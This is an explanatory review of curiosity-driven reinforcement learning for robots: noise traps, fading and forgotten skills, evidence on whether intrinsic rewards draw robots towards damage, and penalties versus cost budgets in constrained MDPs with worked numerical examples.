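The method kept agents exploring in both games when the noise action was available, but its success depends heavily on λ. In the grid world with noise, agents visited 92 new states with λ = 0.1, only 5 with λ = 1, the setting meant to estimate the noise accurately, and 3 with λ = 10. With λ = 0.1, the method worked by overestimating the noise and setting any negative reward to zero. This could also remove the reward for things the robot might have learned. The researchers warn that the variance estimates may be unreliable in unfamiliar places, which is a serious weakness in a method for exploring.

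In theory, a reward for learning progress does not require a separate estimate of noise, but the progress is difficult to measure. The simplest way is to record the error on one observation, update the world model, and check the error on the same observation again. But the error can fall this way even when the observation is pure noise. If the model predicts 0 and the screen shows +1, an update might move the prediction to 0.1, which lowers the squared error for that observation from 1 to 0.81. The robot receives a reward of 0.19 although it has learned nothing about what the screen will show next.

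*Curiosity-Critic* (Bhaskara and Wang, 2026) tested this version in a grid of 900 cells, each showing a pattern of 200 black or white pixels. The patterns stayed fixed in half of the grid and changed at random on every visit in the other half. The paper's own method trains a second network, the critic, to predict how much error will remain after the world model has learned from an observation. The reward is the current error minus the critic's prediction.

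The table shows the world model's error on the predictable half after 35,000 steps, averaged over five runs. Random network distillation rewards novelty by training one network to imitate another that never changes. The reward is the difference between the two networks' outputs, which is large for unfamiliar inputs because the imitation is poor there.

| Reward | Final error on the predictable half |
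|---|---|
| Prediction error | 7.11 |
| Random network distillation, from the pixels | 6.84 |
| Visit counts | 5.59 |
| One-step learning progress | 2.94 |
| No reward, random movement | 2.35 |
| Random network distillation, from the position | 2.22 |
| Prediction error minus the critic's estimate | 1.86 |
| Prediction error minus the true noise level | 1.74 |

A model that predicted grey for every pixel would have an error of 7.07, so the agent that sought prediction error learned essentially nothing about the learnable half of the world. The agent that sought one-step learning progress did much better, but still worse than random movement. Bhaskara and Wang attribute this to how unreliable it is to judge progress from a single observation.

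Bhaskara and Wang's critic came within 5% of the true noise level by step 400, long before the world model had learned the patterns. Learning how hard something is to predict is easier than learning to predict it. The agent spent 71% of its last 5,000 steps in the predictable half, compared with 43% for random movement. However, the experiment was small and designed around this problem, and they have not yet tested the critic on large images or robots.

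*Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) also replaces the single observation with a learned average. A second network predicts how large the error was before the world model's latest update, and the robot's reward is how far the current error falls below that prediction. On the handwritten digits, the reward settled to zero after about 150 steps for both the predictable and the random images. With Mavor-Parker and colleagues' method, this took about 400 steps, and the random images earned a higher reward until then.

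Hou and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, their reward is zero only when the model has gained no information. One assumption is that noise is equally strong everywhere, which is not true of a room with a television. Support for the method therefore has to come mainly from experiments.

The most useful of these experiments for robotics uses a simulated car in a valley, with an extra control that freezes the car and returns random sensor readings. With this noise, their method covered 67% of the possible positions and speeds, compared with 61% for an ensemble and 13% for the noise-subtracting method. Each method had only five runs, and the lead over the ensemble is well within the variation between runs. Without the noise, their method covered less than the ensemble, 77% compared with 91%. Its clearer advantage is that its two networks take less computation than an ensemble.

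A correction for noise can also change how a robot moves. *Learning to See through Action* found that raw prediction error encouraged its simulated arms to make large, jerky movements, because a large movement changes the camera image more and so leads to a larger error. The researchers then trained a second network to estimate the usual error for each situation and action, and rewarded only errors above that level:

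reward = max(0, log(error) − log(expected error))

In the example shown, the movements became much smoother. The correction also reduced the visual model's error by 14.5% relative to curiosity about images alone, compared with a 6.8% reduction using raw prediction error.

Smoother movement would probably mean less wear on a physical arm, though nobody has measured this. The formula rewards errors that are larger than usual but does not penalize smaller ones, so a robot could still earn a steady reward from noise that produces errors of varying size. The study did not test this with a source of pure noise.

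### Skills that come and go

A curious robot that does not get stuck has the opposite problem. Once it learns to predict something, it stops earning reward for it and moves on. Groth, Wulfmeier and colleagues studied this at DeepMind in *Is Curiosity All You Need?* (2021), using SelMo, a system that rewards only prediction error. They trained a simulated JACO arm with two cubes in a bin, and a simulated OP3, a humanoid with 20 joints, for 100,000 episodes each. For the arm, that is about 23 days of continuous movement.

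The arm went through these stages in one typical run:

1. It pushed both cubes around and found that it could pick them up by pushing them up the sloping walls of the bin.
2. After about 15,000 episodes it mostly handled the red cube, and by 25,000 it could lift a cube without using the walls.
3. After about 40,000 it carried cubes out of the workspace and put them down far away.
4. At around 70,000 it balanced cubes on their edges and corners.
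5. After 80,000 it began to move both cubes at once.

The humanoid learned to keep its balance in about 2,000 episodes, because an episode ended early, with no further reward, if it was about to fall. It later learned to walk with swinging arms, stand on one foot, sit down safely and leap backwards.

The robot has only one policy, though, so each new behaviour overwrites the last, and the arm did not stay good at lifting the red cube. Groth and colleagues saved a copy of the policy every 100 episodes, then gave a new learner five of these copies to use as skills. With copies saved between episodes 10,000 and 30,000, the new learner mastered lifting the red cube about as fast as one trained with a series of hand-designed practice rewards. This method avoids designing those rewards, but someone still has to know which part of the training to take the copies from. It is still an open question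 how a robot could recognise for itself which skills are worth keeping.

The robot's constantly changing behavior matters more for safety than the skills it loses. After 25,000 episodes, an engineer would have seen the arm lifting cubes inside a bin. By 40,000, it was carrying them outside its workspace, though neither the reward nor the program had changed. A safety test of a curious robot therefore covers only its behavior at that stage, unless the engineer stops the learning or limits what the robot can do at every later stage.

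### When distraction is dangerous

A robot that stares at a screen in an empty laboratory wastes electricity and time, but the trap becomes a safety problem when the robot has to do something physical to get its next surprise. Wheels that spin on gravel wear down, and an arm that drops a bunch of keys thousands of times wears out its gears and the keys. If the surprise comes from a person, the robot may learn to approach people or block their way because their reactions are hard to predict. This worry is reasonable, but the problem has not been observed so far. Researchers have measured nearly all such traps in games, mazes and grids.

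Distraction can also cause harm later because of what the robot failed to learn. In Bhaskara and Wang's grid, the distracted agent learned nothing about the predictable half of its world. A robot that spent its training watching a doorway may have a world model that can't predict what happens at the top of the stairs, and a safety system that relies on that model may not prevent a fall.

Remedies for distraction can create a new risk if engineers confuse low reward with low danger. A patch of floor where the wheels slip at random eventually teaches the robot nothing new, so a good correction for noise reduces the reward for exploring it to zero. The robot should then stop seeking it out, but it should still slow down there because the floor is slippery. The part of the system that controls speed therefore needs to receive the noise estimate.

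Curiosity does not always make a robot collide more. *DREAMer-VXS* (Chakraborty, 2025) rewarded a simulated ground vehicle for surprise as well as for exploring new areas. The vehicle crashed in 9% of runs, compared with 11% without the reward for surprise, and explored much more thoroughly. This is weak evidence, because the simulated world was flat and the vehicle also lost 50 points for every collision. Without such a penalty, none of the corrections for noise would keep a robot away from a wall, because they remove the reward only for what the robot cannot learn, and it can learn some things about a crash.

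## Does curiosity draw a robot towards damage?

A curious robot might return to a harmful contact for the same reason it returns to anything else: the contact earns intrinsic reward. The argument that this will happen has four premises:

1. Harmful events are rare in the robot's experience.
2. The world model predicts rare events badly.
3. A badly predicted event earns a large intrinsic reward.
4. Nothing in the robot's objective subtracts enough to cancel that reward.

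If all four hold, causing harm pays better than avoiding it.

Suppose each command turns a joint by 10 degrees, and the world model's prediction is usually off by 0.1 degrees. While the robot moves at random, one command in a thousand runs the joint into its mechanical stop, so it turns only 2 degrees. The model has hardly any examples of this and still predicts 10. A robot rewarded for squared prediction error gets a reward of 0.01 for an ordinary movement and 64 for hitting the stop, which is 6,400 times as much. Once the policy has found the stop, it can hit it on every attempt.

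Each premise can fail. Harm is usually rare, partly because people prevent it. A robot that people have carefully kept from falling has almost no falls in its data, so falling stays novel. But a rare event isn't always hard to predict. A model that has learned where the left elbow stops may correctly predict where the right one does. The third premise depends on which intrinsic reward the designer chose. Novelty and prediction error give a high reward for a first collision, while empowerment gives little for a jammed arm. The fourth premise fails if the designer adds a penalty, or if damage reduces the robot's future reward enough.

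None of the usual intrinsic rewards includes a term for harm, so a robot that goes to a dangerous place is more plausibly attracted by something hard to predict there than by the harm itself. In that case, it would go just as readily if the place were safe but equally unpredictable. This still counts as damage-seeking, because the reward draws the robot to places where it gets damaged.

Robots without curiosity also get damaged. The walking robot built by Lupu and colleagues, for example, wore down its feet. A researcher who blames curiosity for damage therefore has to show that a curious robot encounters the danger more often than one that explores in some other way.

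### An iCub at the limits of its cables

Frank, Leitner and colleagues (2014), in *Curiosity driven reinforcement learning for motion planning on humanoids*, came closest to making that comparison on a real robot. Cables move the shoulder joints of their iCub, and the cables' lengths rule out some combinations of joint angles. They warn that a controller that ignores these limits "can and will break the iCub's cables". A protective layer between the learner and the motors therefore pushed the arm back from its limits and from collisions.

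The learner controlled three shoulder joints and the elbow. Each joint could be set to 25%, 50% or 75% of its range, which gave 81 postures. From each posture the learner could try to reach any of 16 neighbouring ones, so it had 1,296 possible moves. After each move, it recorded the posture closest to where the arm ended up. The first experiment covered 4,000 moves and took about 12 hours, or 11 seconds per move.

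For each move, the world model kept a tally of where the arm had ended up. The reward was information gain, the divergence between the proportions in the tally after a try and those before it. Each tally started with 2 for "stayed put" and 2 for "reached the target". If the first real try succeeds, the tally becomes 2 and 3, so the proportions change from 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.4 and 0.6. The reward is

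0.4 × ln(0.4/0.5) + 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.5) = 0.0201

The learner predicted that each move would earn the same reward as last time. Its initial tallies gave every untried move a value of 0.0589. The table shows how the reward then changes.

| | Move works as expected | Arm always stops at the same wrong posture | Arm ends up somewhere new each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first try | 0.0589 | 0.0589 | 0.0589 |
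| First try | 0.0201 | 0.0487 | 0.0487 |
| Second try | 0.0095 | 0.0196 | 0.0345 |
| Third try | 0.0052 | 0.0103 | 0.0283 |

Over three tries, a move deflected by a limit earns a total reward of 0.079, compared with 0.035 for a move that works. The reward therefore encourages the learner to return to the limits, even though nothing in the reward refers to cables.

The researchers compared this learner with one that moved at random and one that always chose the move it had tried least often from its current posture. The curious learner tried all 1,296 moves in about half the time the least-tried rule needed, and it generally spread its tries more evenly than either alternative. But it repeated a few moves many times, and these were the ones that ran into the cable limits.

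The limits alone probably don't explain so many repeats. If the calculation in the table continues, the reward falls below 0.001 on the eighth try for a move that works and on the tenth for a move that always stops at the same wrong posture. For a move that reaches its target half the time and otherwise stops at one other posture, this takes about 20 tries. Some of the iCub's moves also reached the target on one try and ended elsewhere on another, although nothing around the arm changed and each move always ran the same code. Frank and colleagues attribute this to the mechanics and control systems of a light, cable-driven robot, which can't repeat its movements exactly. The robot was therefore probably most attracted to limits where the outcome varied between tries.

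The protective layer makes the result harder to interpret. The layer pushed the arm away from its limits, which helped produce the unexpected outcomes that earned the reward. It also let the robot return to those limits repeatedly, whereas an unprotected arm might have snapped a cable before it formed any habit. The experiment is good evidence that information gain can draw a real robot to its physical limits, but it doesn't show how soon an unprotected robot would break.

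### The iCub and the table

In the second experiment, the robot stood at a work table and moved both arms and its torso, 12 joints in all. With three settings per joint, a single learner would have faced 531,441 postures. The researchers instead used three learners, one for each arm and one for the torso, and none had information about what the others were doing. The robot made 18,000 moves in about 50 hours.

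Each arm could reach all of its 81 postures when the torso was upright, but some of the same arm movements made a hand touch the table when the robot bent forward. The arm's learner could not observe the torso, so the same command worked at one moment and failed at another. These movements had many possible outcomes (as in the right-hand column of the table), and their reward faded most slowly.

Over time, the iCub began to lean forward, lower its arms and touch the table often. It alternated between this and testing its cable limits, switching as the reward for each declined. The learners for the two arms developed very similar preferences, although they shared no information. In the lowest postures, a hand or elbow was within 2 centimetres of the table.

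Because the table did not move, a learner that tracked the torso could have learned to predict the contact. Without that information, the robot kept being drawn to an ordinary obstacle. A robot can be drawn to a person hidden behind a shelf for the same reason.

Exploring its limits can also teach the robot to be safer later. Frank and colleagues point out that if a designer replaces curiosity with a task reward, the planner will tend to avoid moves with uncertain outcomes. The iCub would then use the model it built by touching the table to avoid the table.

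### Lava next to ice

*From Curiosity to Competence* (Mantiuk, Zhou and Wu, 2025) tested how agents with different intrinsic rewards deal with danger in a simulated grid. The agent could step forwards, turn left or turn right. Walls blocked its way, ice made it slide unpredictably, and lava ended the attempt. It started in a corner whose only exit was a narrow gap between walls and lava. Beyond the gap, it could reach a larger area by a short route over the ice or by a longer, more reliable one.

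The first set of agents knew their exact position and learned how the grid worked by counting the outcomes of each action. Each agent ran for five rounds of 10,000 steps. The agent that sought information gain discovered the most new states, but it also died often because it kept returning to the ice to learn where it would slide, and slid into the lava. Removing the lava would have made the agent safe without reducing its incentive to explore the ice.

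The agent that sought empowerment stayed where it started and never died. The agent did better when given the sum of the two rewards than with either alone. It explored most of the grid, left uncontrollable areas once it had recognised them, and made more discoveries per death.

Empowerment helps because it is high on firm ground, where each action has its own predictable result, and low on ice. But Mantiuk and colleagues calculated empowerment only one step ahead, so firm ground at the edge of the lava scores as high as firm ground anywhere else. The combined reward therefore discourages slipping, but it gives the agent little reason to stay away from danger when the ground is firm.

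A second set of agents, which used DreamerV3 to learn from images over a million steps, benefited less. One reason may be that their version of information gain was less exact. It measured how much each new image changed the model's estimate of the current situation, which can stay high when the images are random. In a separate test with walls that moved at random, this reward fixed the agent's attention on the walls. Even the first result comes from five rounds in one small grid, so it supports the idea of combining the rewards but doesn't show how well that would work on a robot.

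### Interest fades, if the robot remembers

The most direct objection to the damage-seeking argument is that a robot's interest in danger is temporary. Once it has learned exactly where a joint stops, it gains nothing more by hitting the stop. The iCub's reward at its limits did decline.

Whether the hardware survives the learning phase depends on how many tries the robot needs. Ten gentle contacts with a table probably do little harm, but a cable loaded beyond its strength breaks on the first try, before the robot has learned anything.

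An agent's interest in something familiar can also return, because neural networks tend to lose old knowledge as they learn new things, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. *Neuro-Inspired Fragmentation and Recall to Overcome Catastrophic Forgetting in Curiosity* (Hwang, Hong and colleagues, 2023) examines this problem in the video game Jamesbond, where the player moves in one direction and cannot go back. The researchers recorded an agent's last moments before it died, then measured how much novelty reward those moments would earn at later stages of training. The reward was lower after 60 million frames than after 20 million, but it had risen again by 100 million. The researchers suggest that by then the agent was spending more time in an ocean stage with different scenery and enemies, and had forgotten the earlier scene.

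The iCub stored its tallies as counts, so they could not fade like this. Hwang and colleagues address the fading by keeping separate novelty networks for different parts of the world and reloading the right one when the agent returns to that part.

Even with a perfect memory, a physical robot could return to exploring its limits because wear changes its body. Worn feet grip differently and a stretched cable stops the arm at a new angle, so the world model makes errors where it used to be accurate. Damage could then renew the reward for the behaviour that caused it. This follows from how the rewards work, but nobody seems to have tested it.

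### Why curious game players stay alive

The best-known evidence against damage-seeking comes from video games. In their large-scale study, Burda and colleagues trained agents with prediction error as their only reward. They also removed the signal that marks the end of a game, because it can reveal the game's aim. For example, in Breakout, where the player bounces a ball to knock out bricks, an agent that earns +1 for every moment alive scores well without any curiosity.

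Without the signal, dying was just another change on the screen, yet the agents still learned to avoid it. In Breakout, the pattern of remaining bricks becomes more complicated as the game goes on. When the player runs out of lives, the bricks return to their starting rows, which the agent has seen many times and can predict, so staying alive is more interesting than dying.

But an agent that avoids death can still put itself in danger. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) describes an agent in Montezuma's Revenge, a game full of deadly obstacles. Once the agent had collected all the points it could reliably get, it often kept interacting with things that could kill it. It jumped back and forth over a moving skull, passed between laser gates, and stepped on and off bridges that disappear. Agents in another game, Pitfall!, behaved similarly.

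The researchers suggest that these moments may stay interesting because they are hard to reach and therefore rare in the agent's experience. This is the first premise of the damage-seeking argument. Randomness is a less likely explanation, because this reward measures how unfamiliar a view is and does not depend on predicting what happens next. In one game they examined closely, the reward also jumped when the agent lost a life or narrowly escaped an enemy. However, they only observed the dance with the skull and did not count how often it happened.

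### Would boredom protect a robot that people repair?

Curiosity discourages an agent from dying in a game only as long as restarting is dull. Suppose a robot receives a reward of 1 at every step while exploring a new room, and damage would send it back to a familiar place where it receives nothing. With a discount factor of 0.99, staying in the room is worth 100. If the robot needs 200 dull steps to get back, restarting is worth 0.99²⁰⁰ × 100, or about 13, so the damage itself would have to give a reward of at least 87 to be worthwhile. If an engineer puts the robot down 10 steps from the room, restarting is worth about 90, and a reward of 10 is enough.

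Repairs may reduce the learner's return even less than that. Many learning programs count only the steps on which the robot acts. If the program pauses while an engineer replaces a cable, a three-day repair takes up no steps and does not reduce the return, although the laboratory loses three days.

The restart itself may also be interesting to the robot. A person who resets a real scene puts the objects down in slightly different places, and a repaired joint may move differently, whereas a game begins with the same picture each time. Some exploration methods make restarting attractive by design. The learner in *Deep Curiosity Search* (2018) wipes its record of visited places at the start of each game, so every location becomes interesting again. *Interesting Object, Curious Agent* (2021) notes that if a learner's visit counts always reset at the end of an attempt, the starting states will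 always earn a higher reward. Forgetting can have the same effect by accident. Hwang and colleagues found that the novelty reward for the opening picture in Jamesbond kept rising during training, even though the picture was identical in every game.

A mishap can carry little penalty for a robot that learns by exploring. In *ALAN*, Mendonca, Bahl and Pathak (2023) let a real Franka arm explore two toy kitchens, rewarding it for visible changes in the scene and for disagreement among models about what would change. People stepped in only for safety or when the arm could not undo what had happened, such as when a knife or pan had fallen. A falling pan changes the image a great deal, so the arm may well have earned reward for dropping it before a person put it back.

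The reward excluded changes in the arm's position because the software removed the arm from the images before comparing them. This probably weakened any attraction to the arm's joint limits, but it also directed the arm towards contact with objects. The study does not report that the arm broke anything.

*Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) concludes that curiosity can't ensure safety, since the agent in the games avoids death only because restarting is boring. This seems right, because the protection comes from how the game restarts. A laboratory that repairs its robot quickly and resets it close to where it was working removes much of that protection.

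### Damage that nobody can repair

A robot damaged beyond repair loses all the reward it could have earned later. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) defines death as the point after which an agent no longer observes or acts, and proves that for an agent that maximises reward, this is equivalent to entering a state where the reward is always zero.

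If rewards are never negative and at least one available action has a positive value, an agent that knows how its environment works will never choose an action that leads to certain, immediate death, because death has a value of zero. Prediction error and information gain are never negative, and a dead robot learns nothing and so earns no further reward. The theorem therefore seems to suggest that rewarding curiosity would discourage a robot from destroying itself.

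The result reverses if all rewards are negative. Breaking down ends the rewards and so gives a return of zero, which is then the best available, and the agent chooses certain breakdown if it can. A designer could create this situation by accident, for example by subtracting 0.5 per step for energy use when curiosity earns only 0.2. With a discount factor of 0.99, continuing forever is then worth −30, while breaking down at once is worth 0. Burda and colleagues mention the same effect in games, where an agent with negative rewards tries to finish as quickly as possible.

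The theorem also assumes that the agent already understands its environment, but a robot explores because it doesn't yet understand its own. Martin and colleagues also studied an agent that is still learning, using AIXI, an idealised learner that considers every environment a computer could simulate. The longer AIXI survives, the closer its estimated risk of dying on its current path gets to zero, whatever the true risk is, because all its observations come from moments it survived. Similarly, a robot that has strained a cable 500 times without breaking it has no record of a break, even if the next strain will cause one.

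The risk of damage also depends on how the designer handles the end of an attempt. In the random network distillation study, Burda and colleagues compared agents whose intrinsic return stopped at "game over" with agents whose return carried on into the next game. When curiosity was the only reward, the second group explored more rooms, reaching 21 in one run. The researchers argue that stopping the return could make an agent too cautious, since losing a game only means spending time replaying it. That caution would be useful for a robot that might snap a cable. A designer who copies the setting that works best in games would be training the robot as if a breakdown only wasted a little time.

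### A curious robot that became more careful

Curiosity can also make a robot safer in the long run. *The role of intrinsic motivations in attention allocation and shifting* describes a simulated wheeled robot that had to find food and water, avoid obstacles, and survive for three minutes in a 16-square-metre area. It received a penalty of 1,500 if it failed. One version also earned a reward for unfamiliar sensor readings, but only when its energy was well above what it needed.

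For the first 250 attempts, the curious robot survived for less time than the ordinary one, but it then overtook it. The curious robot was surviving to the end by about attempt 300, and the ordinary robot by about attempt 450. After training, the curious robot scored 0.61 on a safety measure that rises when a robot stays further from obstacles and checks for them more often, while the ordinary robot scored 0.38. Curiosity also led the robot to look for food and water before it urgently needed them.

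This result is encouraging, but it depends on the large penalty and on switching curiosity off when energy runs low. On hardware, a robot that takes more risks in its first 250 attempts may not last long enough to become the safer one.

### No documented case of a robot broken by curiosity

Searches of the research literature found no documented case of curiosity driving a physical robot to break itself. The nearest example comes from software. When Burda and colleagues let two curiosity-driven agents control both sides of the game Pong, the rallies eventually became so long that the program running the game failed. Its background colours changed at random, and it stopped responding to the agents.

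The absence of broken robots is only weak evidence that curiosity is safe, because few physical robots have had the chance to damage themselves this way. Frank and colleagues list earlier curious machines, including an arm that stacked objects using ready-made pick-and-place movements and a one-joint LEGO arm. All of them had much simpler choices than a humanoid that controls its own joints. The iCub had its protective layer, and Mendonca and colleagues' arm needed fewer than 150 short attempts in the toy kitchens, with people ready to step in.

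Simulations give more reason for concern. In *Learning Gentle Object Manipulation with Curiosity-Driven Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), a simulated hand driven by surprise alone produced peak impacts of 5 to 15 newtons, which the paper describes as impractical for real robots prone to wear.

Even if a curious robot did break, it might be hard to tell whether curiosity was the cause, since robots without curiosity also wear out. A better test would run curious, random and task-driven learners on the same robot with the same protective layer, and count how often the layer intervenes. This would measure the attraction to damage without breaking the robot. The iCub study came close to this test, but it counted how often the robot tried each move and did not report how hard the arm would have hit its limits.

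## Should harm be punished or forbidden?

A designer who wants a curious robot to stop ramming its joints can subtract a penalty from its reward each time it does so. Alternatively, the designer can record harm as a separate number, called cost, and limit its total. With a penalty, a large enough reward can still outweigh any amount of harm. A limit rules that out in principle, although robots often exceed their limits while they learn.

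### A robot hand that learned to press gently

In *Learning Gentle Object Manipulation with Curiosity-Driven Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Huang, Zambelli and colleagues tested a penalty on the Shadow Dexterous Hand, a robot hand with five fingers and 24 joints. The hand is prone to wear because its 20 motors pull on tendons. It received 20 commands a second, had a touch sensor in each fingertip, and worked with a single block.

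The researchers defined impact as the increase in force from one step to the next:

m = max(0, fₜ₊₁ − fₜ)

Here fₜ is the force on a fingertip at step t, in newtons. Each fingertip then loses

penalty = m × (1 − a(m)), where a(m) = 1 / (1 + e^(2(m − 2)))

The function a(m) describes how acceptable an impact is. It is close to 1 for a light touch and close to 0 for a hard blow.

| Impact in one step (newtons) | Acceptability | Penalty |
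|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.12 | 2.64 |
| 5 | 0.002 | 4.99 |

A finger that reaches 5 newtons in one step receives a penalty of 4.99, while one that gets there in ten steps of 0.5 newtons, over half a second, receives only about 0.24 in total.

In simulation, the hand first explored without a task. Its intrinsic reward was surprise, measured by how unlikely each outcome was under its world model. Adding the penalty reduced the hardest impact in each attempt from 5–15 newtons to 0–5 newtons, but the hand then mostly explored unusual finger positions and touched the block only a little.

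The researchers next gave the hand a task reward of 1 for pressing the block with more than 5 newtons. With both this reward and the penalty, the hand learned to avoid all contact. A gentle press would have earned a net reward of about 0.76, but the hand had never pressed hard enough to earn the reward, so it had experienced only the penalties. Adding a reward for general surprise did not solve this, because the hand could find plenty of surprise by moving its fingers in the air.

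What worked was curiosity about the penalty itself. A separate ensemble of five networks predicted the penalty for each action, and the hand earned a reward when the prediction was wrong. Rewarding every such error would have encouraged hard blows, as long as they were badly predicted. Huang and colleagues therefore gave each contact the reward

a′ × surprise − (1 − a′) × penalty

The weight a′ is near 1 when the penalty is mild and near 0 when it is severe. The hand therefore receives a reward for a light touch with an unexpected penalty, but almost only the penalty for a hard blow, however surprising it was. The hand needs to learn that hard blows are bad, but not exactly how bad.

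| Reward | Result of the pressing task in simulation |
|---|---|
| Task reward only | Learned quickly, with hard impacts |
| Task reward and penalty | Avoided contact |
| Task reward, penalty and general surprise | Avoided contact |
| Task reward, penalty and surprise about the penalty | Learned just as quickly, and built up the force gradually |

A second task used a simulated fragile block, which broke if an impact exceeded 3 newtons. Breaking it ended the attempt with a reward of −0.5, and a successful press earned 5. With the task reward alone, the hand broke the block a few times and then stayed away from it. Policies trained with the impact penalty did better, and those also rewarded for curiosity about the penalty learned fastest. The impact penalty probably helped because it rises gradually, which let the hand distinguish a light touch from a near-break, whereas the −0.5 came only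 after the block broke.

The researchers then trained the physical hand for 25,000 steps, with three runs per method, on a foam block attached to a force sensor. Only the hand driven by curiosity about the penalty learned both tasks well. A hand driven by general surprise kept exploring its own complicated movements. With random actions or a standard curiosity method, the hand sometimes hit the block, often with more than 5 newtons of force.

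These results show that a penalty and curiosity can work together on real hardware, but there were only three runs and both tasks were simple. A "break" meant an impact above 3 newtons, and the foam never broke. The reported impacts on the physical hand exclude failed presses, which may have been rougher. The researchers had too little data on actual damage to work out which impacts cause it, so they chose the shape of the penalty manually.

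### Why the size of a penalty is hard to choose

Huang and colleagues considered using limits instead. A cap on motor force would have to be high enough for the most forceful moment of a task, such as hitting a nail with a hammer, and would then allow that much force throughout the task. To cap total impact, the designer would have to know in advance how much impact the task needs. They preferred to put the trade-off into the reward, so that a more important task gets a larger reward and justifies rougher handling. This makes sense for wear on a tendon but is much less acceptable for injuries, because doubling the reward for a delivery would double the amount of harm worth causing to complete it.

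Even where a trade-off is acceptable, small changes in the penalty can greatly change what the robot learns. In *Constrained Policy Optimization*, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated four-legged robot to run in a wide circle while staying inside a narrower safe zone. They multiplied the penalty for leaving the zone by a fixed weight and subtracted the result from the reward. With a weight of 1, the robot earned its reward but also accumulated very large penalties. When the weight was 5, it avoided the penalties but never learned to earn any reward.

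Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, point out that designers usually find a workable penalty weight by trial and error, with each trial requiring a complete training run. One of their examples, which did not involve a robot, took seven runs. On a physical robot, each run would also wear down gears and cables.

Curiosity makes the choice even harder because intrinsic rewards shrink as the robot learns. Suppose hitting a joint stop at first earns 64 for prediction error, as in the earlier example, and the designer sets a penalty of 50. The robot still gains 14, so it hits the stop again. Once the world model's error has halved, the same collision earns only 16 and the penalty outweighs it, but by then the robot has hit the stop several times. After that, the robot may avoid anything that carries even a small chance of a collision, because the penalty is thousands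 of times larger than the 0.01 an ordinary movement earns.

### Setting a limit on cost

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) is a learning problem with a reward, at least one cost, and a budget for each cost. With one cost, the robot looks for the policy π that solves

maximise J_R(π), subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

J_R is the expected discounted return. J_C is the expected discounted cost, which is the sum c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + … averaged over everything that might happen, where cₜ is the cost at step t. The designer chooses the budget d, in the same units as the cost.

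Ramirez and colleagues argue that a stated budget makes a requirement easier to enforce. Anyone can check whether a robot stayed within the budget, and raising it is a visible decision. Lowering a penalty weight relaxes the requirement just as much, but it can look like routine tuning.

Suppose a delivery robot can take a fast route, which earns 10 and has a 0.2 chance of a collision, or a slow one, which earns 6 and has a 0.02 chance. Each collision has a cost of 1, and the budget is 0.05 per trip. If the robot takes the fast route on a fraction q of its trips, its expected cost is

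0.2q + 0.02(1 − q) = 0.02 + 0.18q

This equals 0.05 when q is one sixth. The expected reward is then 6 + 4/6, or about 6.67.

| Policy | Expected reward | Collisions per trip |
|---|---|---|
| Always fast | 10 | 0.20 |
| Always slow | 6 | 0.02 |
| Fast one time in six | 6.67 | 0.05 |

The best policy within the budget is therefore partly random. *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* (2020) stresses that this can be true of CMDPs in general. A fixed penalty does not lead the robot to the best policy. With a penalty weight λ, the fast route is worth 10 − 0.2λ and the slow one 6 − 0.02λ. These are equal when λ is 4/0.18, or about 22.2. Below that weight, the robot always takes the fast route and collides four times as often as the budget allows. Above it, the robot always takes the slow route. At exactly that weight, every mixture of the two routes scores the same, so the robot has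 no reason to pick the right one.

*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) shows the same problem with a robot that must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions. No fixed weighting of the rewards guarantees that the robot learns to do this.

In some problems, no penalty weight makes the right answer score best. Ramirez and colleagues consider choosing an angle x between 0° and 90° to make cos x as small as possible while keeping sin x below a limit. If the limit is 0.5, the answer is 30°. Replacing the limit with a penalty on sin x gives 90° when the weight is below 1 and 0° when it is above 1. At a weight of exactly 1, those two angles tie and 30° scores worse than both.

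### What a budget of 0.05 allows

A robot that meets the budget exactly still collides on one trip in twenty. Over 100 trips, it has less than a 1% chance of avoiding every collision. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the general point that a limit on expected cost does not guarantee that any particular run stays within that limit.

The average also doesn't show how unevenly the risk is distributed. Two thirds of the collisions happen on the one sixth of trips that use the fast route, so people who live along that route face four times the budgeted risk each time the robot passes. Because every collision has a cost of 1 in this example, a scraped wall and a broken arm count equally toward the limit. A designer could give injuries a higher cost or a separate, much smaller budget. But a budget of zero would rule out both routes.

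### A penalty that adjusts itself

Most methods for solving a CMDP use a Lagrangian, which turns the limit into a penalty with an adjustable weight:

L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d), with λ ≥ 0

To see why this works, suppose the robot chooses a policy to maximize L, and a second process then sets λ to minimize L. If the policy exceeds the budget, the second process can raise λ without limit and push L towards minus infinity. If the policy stays below the budget, L is smallest when λ = 0, which leaves only the reward. The robot's best choice is therefore the policy with the highest reward that respects the budget, which solves the original problem.

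The method then reverses the order. It fixes λ first, which gives an ordinary learning problem with the reward r − λc, and then looks for the λ whose best policy gives the smallest L. In the route example,

L = 6 + 4q − λ(0.18q − 0.03)

For λ below 22.2, always taking the fast route gives the largest L, which is 10 − 0.15λ. For λ above 22.2, always taking the slow route does, giving 6 + 0.03λ. The smallest of these maximum values is 6.67, at λ = 22.2, where the two lines cross. This equals the reward of the best mixture, so reversing the order does not change the answer.

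Primal-dual training searches for the policy and λ at the same time. After each round, it updates the weight:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_C − d))

The step size η controls how fast λ changes. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls λ a "learned price of constraint violation", which rises when the robot is over budget and falls when it is under. The table shows the route example with η = 20 and λ starting at 0, assuming the robot finds the best policy for the current λ in every round.

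| Round | λ | Route | Chance of collision per trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–8 | 0, rising to 21 | Fast | 0.20 |
| 9–11 | 24, falling to 22.8 | Slow | 0.02 |
| 12 | 22.2 | Fast | 0.20 |
| 13–17 | 25.2, falling to 22.8 | Slow | 0.02 |
| 18 | 22.2 | Fast | 0.20 |

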